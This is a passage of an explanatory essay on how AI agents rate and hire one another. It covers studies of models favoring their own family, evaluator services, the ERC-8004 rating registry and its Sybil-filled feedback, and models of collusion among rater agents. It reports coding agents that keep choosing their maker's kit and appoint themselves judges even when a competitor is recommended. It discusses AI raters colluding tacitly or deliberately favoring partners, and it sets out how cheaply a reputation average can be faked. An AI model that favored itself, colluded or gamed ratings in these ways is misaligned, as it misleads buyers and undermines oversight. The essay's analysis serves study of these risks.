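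Shared standards are harder to correct because the rating may be accurate for some buyers. If the retailer's agent favors long comments, its rating of 95 is useful to other agents that favor them, since they will probably rate the script highly too. The rating is less useful to the people paying for the work, who may want something else.

Sellers could exploit these biases without changing the model that does the work. In the reading test, stronger judges moved toward an answer they had rejected when it came with an explanation in their own words. A coding agent might therefore earn better ratings if the model that most buyers' agents use wrote the note accompanying each script. The explanations happened to help correct answers in that test, but a persuasive note could help a faulty script just as well.

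## Who chooses and rates AI agents today?

In most experiments so far, researchers decided which model judged which work. In a market, agents make these decisions themselves, and they choose whom to hire before they have any work to rate. If buyers' agents tend to hire agents built on related models, most of the work they rate will come from related models.

### Do agents delegate to their own family?

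*DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let each of 11 models from seven companies delegate parts of its work to any of the others. The helper saw only the description of the subtask and sent its answer back to the model that had asked. The tasks came from three existing benchmarks: GAIA (research questions that require several tools), τ-bench (customer service conversations), and BFCL (sequences of software calls).

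Four of the companies had two models in the pool. Each of these eight models therefore had one sibling among its ten possible helpers, and would have called it 10% of the time if it had chosen at random. The researchers divided the actual share by this 10%:

| Model delegating | Its sibling | Number of delegations | Share sent to the sibling, relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | 52 | 3.65 |
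| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 27 | 1.85 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 594 | 1.53 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 594 | 1.48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | not given | 0.70 |

Anthropic's two models called each other about as often as chance would predict.

GPT-5.5 sent about 19 of its 52 delegations to GPT-5.4, compared with about five expected from random choice. The difference would be far too large to explain by chance if the 52 choices were independent. They may not have been, because a model could delegate up to ten times within one task and worked on the same tasks under several conditions.

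The bigger problem is that the 10% baseline treats all ten helpers as equally good. Gao and colleagues did not control for quality, so their ratio, like a row comparison of judges, mixes a family's strength with the preference for it. For example, with no information about their peers, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 93% on GAIA and Gemini 3 Flash scored 41%. That gap is a good reason for Flash to call Pro more often than chance and for Pro to call Flash less often. Models from other companies also sent Google's and Anthropic's models more than their share of the work.

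GPT-5.5's choices are harder to explain this way. The researchers had placed GPT-5.4 in the middle of three capability tiers and two of the other available helpers in the top tier. A fairer test would compare how often GPT-5.5 and other companies' models called GPT-5.4 for similar subtasks.

### Do ratings help agents choose?

Gao and colleagues also tested whether descriptions of the other models led to better choices. They used a fifth of the tasks to measure each model's success rate at seven skills, such as calculation and finding information. On the remaining tasks, they counted how often a model delegated to the peer with the highest measured success rate at the relevant skill. A random choice would pick that peer about 10% of the time.

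| What the delegating model could see | Delegations to the best measured peer |
|---|---|
| Names only | 14.2% |
| Profiles based on developers' claims and public leaderboards | 7.5% |
| Profiles written by LLM judges | 15.5% |
| Measured statistics, included in its instructions | 20.8% |
| Measured statistics, available only on request | 29.5% |

Profiles written by two judges from outside the pool, Grok 4 and Llama 4 Maverick, were barely more useful than names alone. The judges wrote them after reading records of each model's work, including whether it succeeded. Neither judge was assessing itself or a model from its own family, so family preference can't explain the weak result. The judges did disagree a good deal, with an average correlation of 0.54 between their rankings of a model's skills.

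Measured statistics had a built-in advantage, because the researchers used the same statistics to decide which peer was best. A model could have chosen the best peer every time by picking the highest number, but even the best-informed models chose that peer in less than a third of their delegations. Profiles based partly on developers' claims did worse than no profile at all, which is a bad sign for marketplaces where sellers describe their own agents.

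Average task scores were nearly the same in all five conditions, even where models made better choices, partly because models seldom delegated. Even on GAIA, where they delegated most often, they averaged at most 0.41 delegations per task. The researchers estimate that sending every task to the best measured peer could have raised scores by 15 to 31 percentage points, but they call this an optimistic upper bound.

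### Which models do coding agents build in?

A coding agent also chooses models when it writes software that uses one. *The Quiet Bundling*, an article in the newsletter Free Systems, began with a classroom project in which Claude Code built a council of models from five companies and always made Claude the chairman. The researchers then ran about 3,600 tests on Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3.

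In the first set of tests, they labeled pieces of code at random as the work of Claude, Codex or a person. Neither agent gave meaningfully higher grades to code labeled as its own company's. This agrees with the small effects Anthropic found when it changed the author's name on transcripts.

The agents were much less neutral when they had to choose a supplier. Each received 25 unfinished Python programs that needed an AI feature but didn't indicate which company's model to use. Codex chose OpenAI's software kit almost every time, and Claude Code chose Anthropic's more than 80% of the time. The researchers then described the rival's kit as faster and better documented, citing invented benchmark figures. Codex mostly switched, but Claude Code stayed with Anthropic in 88% of runs.

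The agents also preferred their own models as judges. In 30 scenarios, they had to appoint a model for a task such as certifying an election or arbitrating a contract. Both almost always appointed their own when they could name any model. Claude Code still did so 92% of the time when the prompt recommended a competitor.

Most of Claude Code's preference came from the product built around the model. When the researchers ran Opus 4.6 without Claude Code's built-in instructions and tools, it chose Anthropic's kit in only 22% of runs. It appointed itself judge in 7% of runs where the prompt recommended a competitor. Claude Code includes a description of a tool for working with Anthropic's models, and the model cited this description in one recorded chain of reasoning as a reason to choose Anthropic. The article describes no similar rerun for Codex, so Codex's preference could come from the model,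 the product or both.

Choosing the maker's own kit can be sensible, since someone who uses Claude Code probably already has an account with Anthropic. The researchers did not test whether the resulting software was any worse. Their results show that two agents on the same model can make very different choices if their instructions differ. They also show how a developer who asks a coding agent to set up a review could unintentionally have the same model write the work and judge it.

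### How the ERC-8004 registry works

Much of the public evidence on real ratings comes from ERC-8004, the draft standard for agent registries. Its developers launched it on the Ethereum blockchain, a shared public ledger, on January 29, 2026, and on two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a few days later. The registries are programs that run on these blockchains, and anyone can add an entry by paying a small transaction fee.

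The identity registry gives each agent a number and an owner, and links to a file that describes the agent and lists its services. The reputation registry stores feedback. Each entry contains the agent's number, the rater's wallet address (account), a score, and up to two tags that identify what the score measures. An entry can also link to a file with further details, such as proof of payment. The standard includes a third registry for independent checks of an agent's work, but it had not launched on any of the three blockchains by mid-May 2026.

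The reputation registry bars only an agent's owner, and anyone the owner has authorized to manage the agent, from rating it. Because the ban applies to wallet addresses, owners can get around it by putting a little money into a new wallet and rating their agents from there.

The first draft of the registry, which Ethereum published in August 2025, required every rater to register as an agent. A later draft let unregistered clients give feedback, but only with signed permission from the agent they were rating. The registry that launched has neither requirement.

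### Most feedback has no visible job behind it

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* is the most complete study of these records and covers all three blockchains up to May 13, 2026. By then, the blockchains held 173,473 registered agents and about 155,300 pieces of feedback. Few of the agents appear to be working products. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed at least one service.

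The feedback looks even less reliable:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of feedback | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Feedback with no payment proof or link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
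| Median cost of pushing an agent's average to 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Payment proof is optional, so a job may have taken place even when the proof is missing. The researchers therefore checked whether reviewers on Base had ever sent the type of digital-dollar transfer that agents commonly use to pay for services. Only 6.2% had. The others could have paid another way or used free services, but it seems unlikely that most were ordinary paying customers.

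To find Sybil reviewers, the researchers traced which account had first put money into each reviewer's wallet, and where that account's money had come from. They flagged reviewers whose wallets led back to the same source. Shared funding doesn't prove that one party controls the wallets, since a company might fund wallets for many unrelated customers. But the linked reviewers' behavior also looks coordinated, because they moved through long lists of agents and gave many of them the same scores with the same tags.

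Among agents rated by both flagged and unflagged reviewers, the flagged ratings raised the typical agent's average by 11.0 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain. The researchers think the overall pattern looks more like programs automatically filling the registry with ratings than like independent reviews.

### Why a fake rating is so cheap

Faking a reputation costs little because the registry's summary score is a plain average. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, one new rating can move the average to any target *t*:

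new rating = (*n* + 1) × *t* − *n* × *m*

A single rating of 110 (5 × 90 − 4 × 85) would raise the average of the coding agent that had four ratings averaging 85 to 90. The registry accepts such a rating because it doesn't limit scores to 100. It also accepts negative numbers, so one rating could ruin a competitor's average. The agent with the most feedback had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single score of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero.

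Limiting scores to 100 would help only a little. The coding agent would then need two perfect ratings to reach 90 instead of one rating of 110. For the median agent in the study, one extra perfect rating would be enough, so the cost in the table is the fee for a single entry. On Base, the median agent had received $0.70 in payments that the researchers could trace to it, 259 times that fee.

Even honest ratings may not be comparable. The score can be a mark out of 100, a yes or no, a response time or an agent's revenue in dollars. On Ethereum, some raters who used the tag "review" apparently scored out of five and others out of 100. The standard warns against averaging all feedback and lets readers filter it by reviewer and tag. But it relies on outside services to judge which reviewers to trust, and those services did not yet exist at the time of the study.

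### Do agents rate one another?

All this feedback could come from people, agents, or simple programs that use no language model. In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, OB-David looked for agents rating other agents on the main Ethereum blockchain up to June 9, 2026. Such ratings were rare, and most feedback came from ordinary wallets. About 95% of registered agents had no recorded clients.

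An ordinary wallet can belong to a person or to software, so some of these raters may have been agents. The later draft recommends, but does not require, that agents give feedback from the wallet listed in their registration. An agent that rates from another wallet could look like a person.

One reader objected that agents may do much of their coordination and evaluation off the blockchain, so the records could omit an existing trust network. OB-David partly agreed and suggested that Ethereum's high transaction fees keep many interactions off its main blockchain. Agents seemed much more active on Base, where entries are cheaper. But most of the feedback on Base came from flagged reviewers, so including it would not reveal much more about how agents rate one another.

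Payment records also suggest that agents do far more business than the ratings show. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) counted 66.1 million payments made through x402, a system in which a website answers a request with a price and the buyer's software pays automatically. The payments were made on 16 blockchains between March 23 and August 26, 2026, by 162,882 buyers to 50,390 providers. They totaled only $6.1 million, and the median was one cent.

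Owners can inflate these figures by paying themselves from other wallets to make an agent look popular, and a payment doesn't show whether the buyer was satisfied. The small amounts help explain why careful ratings are scarce, because few buyers would spend more on checking a one-cent purchase than on the purchase itself.

### Evaluators that decide who gets paid

For larger jobs, a buyer may want someone to check the work before the seller gets the money. Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, propose a standard way to do this:

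1. The client creates a job, names an evaluator and sets a deadline.
2. The client and the provider agree on a price, and the client deposits the money with a program that holds it.
3. The provider submits the work.
4. The evaluator either accepts it, which pays the provider, or rejects it, which refunds the client.

Once the provider submits the work, only the evaluator can accept or reject it. The evaluator may be the client, a third party or a program. If the evaluator doesn't act before the deadline, the client can get a refund. The draft also recommends recording outcomes as feedback in ERC-8004, so a single verdict could determine both the provider's payment and its reputation.

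The *ERC-8183* draft allows a platform to charge a fee but doesn't set one for evaluators. In a forum post about the draft, one team describes a test version with a fixed fee for each evaluation. The Agent Commerce Protocol, a related payment system from Virtuals, deducts the evaluator's fee when it pays the provider, and refunds the client if the job fails. An evaluator paid only for successful jobs would have a reason to approve poor work, whichever model it ran on.

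Developers are already building evaluators out of language models. In the forum discussion of *ERC-8183*, ThoughtProof's developers describe a test of one such service, in which Claude, GPT-5.4 and a DeepSeek model checked the same work. Two approved it, and the third found the evidence insufficient. The combined score of 0.667 was below the required 0.700, so the service rejected the work. The developers say they chose their thresholds as practical starting points and have not yet calibrated them against real results.

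Another project in the discussion, ClawPlaza, describes a panel of AI agents that settles disputes between evaluators and providers. The panel considers transaction records, past behavior and trust history, and no person can overrule it.

Most of these accounts come from the developers themselves and describe tests or plans. In a later post about *ERC-8183*, one participant reported that ThoughtProof and another evaluator were running on a test network. According to another post, ThoughtProof had approved a first job. It is unclear how many live jobs language models have decided.

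Price could affect which models do this work. Ramji and colleagues point out that an evaluation service with a minimum charge of, for example, $1 makes no sense for a one-cent purchase. ThoughtProof's developers say they can check a ten-cent job with two cheap models for about a tenth of a cent. For a job worth $10,000, they say they would use four or five models, including the most advanced. If other services do the same, a few cheap models could check most small jobs.

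Some evaluators may rely on a provider's reputation as well as the work it has submitted. Sentinel, a service that has scored agents on Virtuals' marketplace since February 2026, suggests that evaluators could automatically reject work from providers with low ERC-8004 scores. If each rejection counted as negative feedback, a provider with a few unfair ratings might struggle to recover, however good its later work was.

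Using an evaluator doesn't prevent ordinary fraud either. A post about *ERC-8183* warns that the records can show a completed job when the client received nothing. This could happen, for example, if the provider secretly controls the evaluator. A dishonest client who acts as the evaluator can also reject good work and take the money back.

### Nobody records the rater's model

Fraud on this scale would hide any effect of shared lineage in the ERC-8004 data. Even if every genuine buyer's agent on Base gave its relatives seven extra points out of 100, most averages would depend far more on flagged reviewers, who wrote 92.6% of the feedback there, than on genuine buyers. Across the three blockchains, only about 12,000 of the 155,300 pieces of feedback came from reviewers without a flag, and very few of those can have come with proof of a job.

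The records don't show which models the agents run on, so better fraud detection alone would not reveal family preference. In the drafts, an agent's registration file has fields for its name, description, services and other registrations, while a feedback file identifies the rater only by wallet address. Neither file has a field for the model. Developers can add one, but nobody checks whether it is accurate, and it could go out of date because some agents let users switch models. ERC-8183 also identifies an evaluator only by its address.

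*Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)*, a proposal on the same research forum, would let an agent prove that it runs an approved model without revealing other details. This could help a marketplace exclude unknown models. But to tell whether a rating came from the seller's own model family, a buyer would need to know which approved model the rater used. The proposal would also let raters give feedback without linking it to their wallets, which would make it harder to trace Sybil reviewers through their funding.

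## What happens to a reputation score when the raters share a model?

Nobody can yet measure how raters sharing a model affects real reputation scores. But researchers have measured in experiments how much AI judges favor related models and how often models make the same mistakes, and we can use those results to calculate how each would change an average rating.

When raters favor their own model family, agents from the largest family get higher scores than their work deserves. Raters that share a model also tend to make the same mistakes, so many ratings give little more information than one, and every agent's score is less reliable than it would be with the same number of independent ratings.

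### A tilt that more ratings don't remove

Suppose coding agents A and B run on different model families and do equally good work. Raters from outside an agent's family give it an average score of q, on a scale from 0 to 1, and raters from its own family add δ to that. If a share s_A of all raters comes from A's family and a share s_B from B's, the agents' averages are q + δs_A and q + δs_B. The difference between them is

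gap = δ × (s_A − s_B)

δ averaged 0.067 across the four open model families that Awuni and colleagues tested. If 70% of raters belong to A's family and 30% to B's, A leads by 0.067 × (0.7 − 0.3) ≈ 0.027, or 2.7 points on a 100-point scale.

This δ may be too high for a market where buyers score one finished job, because it comes from a laboratory panel that chose between pairs of answers. It also varied by model family, from 0.034 for Llama to 0.084 for Gemma, which would put the gap between 0.014 and 0.034. Equal shares of raters don't remove the gap if the two families favor their own to different degrees. With half the raters on Gemma and half on Llama, the Gemma agent would lead by 0.5 × (0.084 − 0.034) = 0.025.

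More ratings reduce the effect of chance but not the raters' shared bias. Suppose ratings are independent yes-or-no votes, about half of them positive. With *n* ratings per agent, the standard error of the difference between the two agents' averages (the typical size of a difference due to chance) is √(0.5/*n*). This falls to 0.027, the size of the gap, at roughly 700 ratings per agent.

| Ratings per agent | Typical difference due to chance | Probability that A is ahead of B |
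|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.354 | 53% |
| 100 | 0.071 | 65% |
| 700 | 0.027 | 84% |
| 2,800 | 0.013 | 98% |

When 90% of ratings are positive, chance differences are smaller, and about 250 ratings are enough for the gap to equal one standard error.

Few agents have that many ratings today. On the Base blockchain, *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* counted 28,592 rated agents, which works out to about four pieces of feedback each. With so few ratings, a typical difference due to chance would be 13 times as large as the tilt. Favoritism would matter most for established agents with thousands of ratings, whose scores buyers have the most reason to trust.

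Whether 2.7 points changes who gets hired depends on how close the competitors are. Awuni and colleagues note that neighboring models in the top ten of the AlpacaEval leaderboard differed by a median of only 1.09 percentage points, although a leaderboard win rate isn't the same as a rating. *PieArena* (2026), which has models negotiate, offers evidence that the tilt can be harmless. Eight judges rated the reputations of 13 models. When the researchers removed every score a judge gave its own family, no model moved more than two places, and the average move was 0.77 places. A panel with several families limits the influence of any one of them, but a market dominated by one family would lack that limit.

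### How many opinions are ten ratings worth?

Suppose each of *n* raters makes a random error with variance σ², and the errors of any two raters have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the sum of their errors has *n* terms of σ², one for each rater, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) ÷ *n*

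With *m* independent raters, the variance would be σ² ÷ *m*. The effective number of raters is the *m* that makes the two equal:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Each rater counts in full when the correlation between raters, ρ, is 0, and all of them together count as one when it is 1. At a correlation of 0.68, ten raters count as 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4 independent raters, and a hundred count as 1.46. Adding more raters can never raise this above 1/ρ, which is about 1.47.

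Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits tend to be "remarkably low."

### Copies of one model

The figure of 0.68 comes from *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026). In a prediction market, traders bet on the answer to a question, and the price combines their estimates. This works well when traders make different mistakes, because the mistakes partly cancel.

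The researchers built a market of ten agents that all ran on Llama 3.1 8B. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, each with one right and one wrong answer. The market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent, a difference within the margin of error. A market of 40 agents was right 69.6% of the time, also no better than a single agent.

In separate runs without a market, agents on the same model had an average error correlation of 0.68, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. Agents on different models had a correlation of 0.40.

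These correlations may overstate those among marketplace ratings. Models can learn the same misconceptions from the same texts, and TruthfulQA tests for such misconceptions. Agents that shared a model also had identical instructions and differed only through the randomness in how a model chooses its words. When Begin and colleagues raised the setting that controls this randomness from 0.3 to 1.0, the correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.54. Buyers' agents from different companies would have different instructions and tools, which might also make their mistakes less alike.

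Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to preference training, in which a model learns to produce answers that people or other models prefer. They compared the open model Tülu 3 before and after this stage. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for the 8-billion-parameter version and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the 70-billion-parameter version. According to them, the training concentrates a model's answers on a few preferred ones, so separate copies give the same answer more often.

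Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found no such increase. They trained three small open models with a reinforcement learning method and used each with two different prompts, making six judges. The average correlation between the judges' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. Both results can be right, because most pairs of judges combined two different models, while the Tülu experiment compared copies of one model. Preference training may make a model more consistent with itself without making it more like other models.

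### Models from different companies

Raters from different companies are also far from independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%.

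Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but only by 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second, after adjusting for other differences. More accurate models tend to share more of their mistakes, even across companies, as Goel and colleagues also found. In one extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

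Models also make similar errors when forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The error was the predicted probability minus the outcome, which counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The correlations between pairs of models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference.

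Some of this correlation is unavoidable because every forecaster's error is measured against the same outcome. Two people who give a coin toss a 50% chance of heads will always miss by the same amount in the same direction, even if they have never met. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but the comparison is fair only if those figures come from yes-or-no questions that are equally hard to predict.

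Better evidence on ratings comes from models acting as judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas the expected number for independent judges was less than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

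In this test, judges from the same model family were only slightly more correlated than judges from different families, with averages of 0.44 and 0.39. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different families and had a correlation of 0.60. Human panels were more independent. Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent raters, depending on the dataset, though this assumes the annotators were interchangeable.

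The newest models may be even more alike. Hossain and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found a similar pattern in a simulated financial market, where two capable models from different companies behaved more alike than two weak models from the same company.

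| Raters | Average error correlation | Number of raters | Effective number | Limit for any number of such raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one small open model (Begin and colleagues) | 0.68 | 10 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Different small open models (Begin and colleagues) | 0.40 | 10 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Judges from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 9 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Five small open judges, each with two prompts (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 10 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
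| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, as forecasters (Spiro) | 0.77 | 3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

(For the last row, Spiro's paper gives an effective number of about 1.3, but the formula gives 1.2.)

### A low effective number doesn't mean bad ratings

The effective number measures how many independent raters a group is worth, not how accurate the group is. On the same 400 pairs, the ten small open judges were worth 3.75 independent raters, and their majority vote was right 60% of the time. The three leading models were worth only 1.4, but their majority vote was right 93% of the time. A buyer would do better to trust the three leading models, even though they are worth fewer independent raters.

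Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, defend the use of a single algorithm in fields such as hiring and lending. They argue that the most common objections fail, and that the others have some force but aren't decisive in general. If nearly all buyers' agents run on the best available model, their ratings may be better than those of a more diverse group. But later buyers may mistake a hundred matching scores for a hundred separate checks.

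Hossain and colleagues show how large that mistake can be. They repeatedly drew samples of 100 pairs and tested whether the ten judges' votes favored one set of answers. In up to 28% of samples, the difference was statistically significant when every vote counted as a separate observation, but not when each pair counted once.

Shared mistakes can also distort scores in a way that depends on ability. Kim and colleagues used one model as the judge, treating its answers as the answer key for the others. Weaker models scored too high because some of their wrong answers matched the key, especially if they came from the same company as the judge. Stronger models scored too low because they lost credit for correct answers to questions the judge had got wrong. In a marketplace, a coding agent that is better than the model most buyers use might be underrated for the same reason.

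Extra ratings don't remove tastes that the raters share. Mukherjee and colleagues compared five AI judges with three people on questions about daily life in India. The judges agreed with one another about whether an answer's language was acceptable as much as the people did (both correlations were 0.36), but the correlation between judges and people was only 0.21. Averaging more judges moved the scores toward the judges' shared opinion, not the human one. The judges came much closer to people on whether an answer met the task's requirements, which is easier to check. There, the correlation between judges and people was 0.42, compared with 0.47 between people.

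### One job or many?

Most of these correlations describe raters who judge the same item. They apply fairly directly to a panel of agents that settles a dispute over one job. They apply less directly to a reputation score, because each buyer usually rates a different job, and mistakes about unrelated jobs can cancel out.

Errors in the ratings won't cancel out if the seller keeps making a mistake that the raters' model overlooks. If the coding agent drops customers whose names are spelled two ways every time it merges databases, 200 buyers' agents may all give it 95, and the last 199 ratings will add almost no information to the first.

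The correlation across jobs is therefore probably well below 0.68, but even a small correlation matters when there are many ratings. At a correlation of 0.05, 700 ratings give only as much information as 19.5 independent ones, and adding more ratings can never raise that above 20. In the earlier yes-or-no example, the typical difference between two agents' averages due to chance would never fall below about 0.16, six times the tilt of 0.027. Family favoritism would be almost impossible to detect by comparing two agents' averages, though it would still help the larger family across thousands of hiring decisions.

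### How a small lead could grow

A higher score brings an agent more work. If developers notice which agents get hired and build new ones on the same model, that model's family grows. If its share of raters grows too, the next round of scores will favor it even more.

AI buyers seem to respond strongly to ratings, sometimes even to small differences. In a shopping experiment, *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) found that a higher rating raised a product's chance of being chosen by 30 to 80 percentage points for 14 of 17 models. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed models eight products that were identical except that one was rated 0.1 stars higher. GPT-4.1 chose that product about 85% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 about 71% and GPT-4o only 28%, compared with 12.5% for a random choice. The tilt of 0.027 is also about 0.1 stars on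 a scale from one to five. Real agents also differ in price, speed and skill, so a gap of this size would usually have less effect.

The following calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes two model families with equally good agents and a δ of 0.067 each. Family A gains one percentage point of the work for every 0.01 by which its agents lead in score. Its share of the raters in each round equals its share of the work in the previous round, and each round starts with fresh ratings.

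| Round | A's share of raters | A's lead in score | A's share of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 0.027 | 72.7% |
| 2 | 72.7% | 0.030 | 75.7% |
| 3 | 75.7% | 0.034 | 79.2% |

After three rounds, A has gained nine percentage points without doing better work, and no agent had to agree to anything or know about the bias. The weakest assumption is that a model's share of the raters follows its share of the work, because a retailer may choose its purchasing agent for reasons unrelated to which coding agents are popular. Old ratings would also slow the process in a real market, because they stay in the average.

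The loop would not start if the two families began at 50% each and favored their own equally, because neither would have a lead to build on. A large enough difference in quality would also stop it. If B's agents are better by 0.03 in round 1, they come out ahead by 0.003, and A starts to lose work. The same improvement in round 3 would not be enough, because A's unearned lead is 0.034 by then. But the tilt can never exceed δ (0.067), so an agent that is better by more than that will come out ahead however many raters belong to its competitor's family.

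Buyers who see how the work turns out would also weaken the loop. If 60% of ratings record whether a script passed a test, and the test doesn't depend on the rater's model, only the other 40% are tilted. A's lead in round 1 would fall from 0.027 to 0.011.

Limiting how much work a seller can take on may also help. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, simulated a freight market in which 50 AI buyers chose among 20 trucking companies for 30 days. On the first day, the three most popular companies received 79% of first choices on average. Their trucks filled up and their prices rose, which sent buyers to other companies, including new ones without ratings. By the end of the month, the top three's share had settled at 42%, still well above the 18% that random choice would produce. Splitting the buyers among GPT, Claude and Gemini had no clear effect, since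 all three models tended to prefer the same company. The ratings were unbiased by design, so the experiment tested how popularity reinforces itself without the added effect of favoritism.

The owner of a coding agent can run many copies of it at once, so a busy agent can still take new jobs. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2025) simulated a labor market in which letting workers take on more jobs at the same time gave those with the best reputations a disproportionate share of the work. Work was shared more evenly when there were more types of job, each with its own reputation score. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone gets an equal share and close to 1 when one worker gets everything, fell from 0.70 with one type of job to 0.24 with 64. The workers in that test were simple programs that acted at random, so it is unclear whether the effect would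 be as large with language models.

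## Can raters collude without agreeing to?

Suppose a marketplace's records show that agents running on one model rate each other's work highly, mark everyone else's down, and win most of the jobs. At least three different causes could produce these records, though a buyer might reasonably suspect that the agents had an agreement.

The raters may share a bias, with each favoring the kind of work its own model produces. Each would then give the same scores even if no other rater existed. They may instead be colluding tacitly, with each inflating its ratings because it expects inflated ratings in return or retaliation for honest ones. Or a rater may deliberately favor another agent to help that agent succeed, even if the rater gets nothing in return.

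Economists who study pricing software make a similar distinction. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) describes collusion as a narrower case of anticompetitive pricing, in which several firms' behavior jointly keeps prices high. A firm that would overcharge regardless of what its rivals did is not colluding in this sense, though its customers pay just as much. By the same standard, raters with a shared bias aren't colluding either.

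### What each cause requires

Shared bias needs very little. The raters must prefer the same kind of work, and enough sellers must produce it.

Tacit collusion needs much more, because an agent must gain something from the ratings it gives. Suppose two agents take turns hiring each other. An inflated rating is worth *g* to the agent that receives it and costs *c* to the agent that gives it, and after each exchange there is a probability δ of another. If both keep inflating, each can expect to gain (*g* − *c*) ÷ (1 − δ) in total. If one of them gives an honest rating, it collects *g* once more, and the other never inflates again. Inflating therefore pays if

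(*g* − *c*) ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ *g*, which simplifies to δ ≥ *c* ÷ *g*

If an agent gains 10 from receiving an inflated rating and loses 2 by giving one, the agents need at least a 20% chance of dealing with each other again to keep colluding. This assumes a grim trigger, in which each agent permanently stops inflating ratings once the other does. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of punishment in its model of price collusion.

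The retailer and the coding company don't meet these conditions. The retailer's agent rates the coding agent, but nobody rates the retailer, so *g* is zero. Tacit collusion becomes possible when the same agents both buy and sell, or when sellers can refuse to serve buyers who leave bad reviews. It might then be easy to sustain, because the retailer loses almost nothing by inflating a rating once it has the script, and even a small chance of a return favor could make that worthwhile.

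To deliberately favor an agent, a rater must know, or believe it knows, whose work it is rating. It must also treat that agent's success as a goal that can outweigh its instructions.

Four changes to a marketplace would help tell these causes apart:

| Change | Shared bias | Tacit collusion | Deliberate favoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different model does the rating | The extra points disappear | They can return if the new model learns to trade favors | They can remain if the new model favors the same agent |
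| The rater can't see who did the work | Little change | They disappear | They disappear |
| The two agents will never deal with each other again | No change | They disappear | Little change |
| Raters earn money for accurate ratings | They shrink only if closer checking reveals the faults | They shrink once accuracy pays more than favors | They may remain, because the rater isn't acting for its own gain |

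These predictions are less reliable in practice. The replacement model may have learned from similar data and share the bias. A rater might still recognize a partner's work by its style when names are hidden. More than one cause can also operate at once, so it helps to run all four tests.

Most of the favoritism measured so far looks like shared bias. The medical judges tested by Ansari and colleagues favored their own answers and those of related models, even though they saw no names and had no partner that could return the favor.

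### Do language models collude tacitly?

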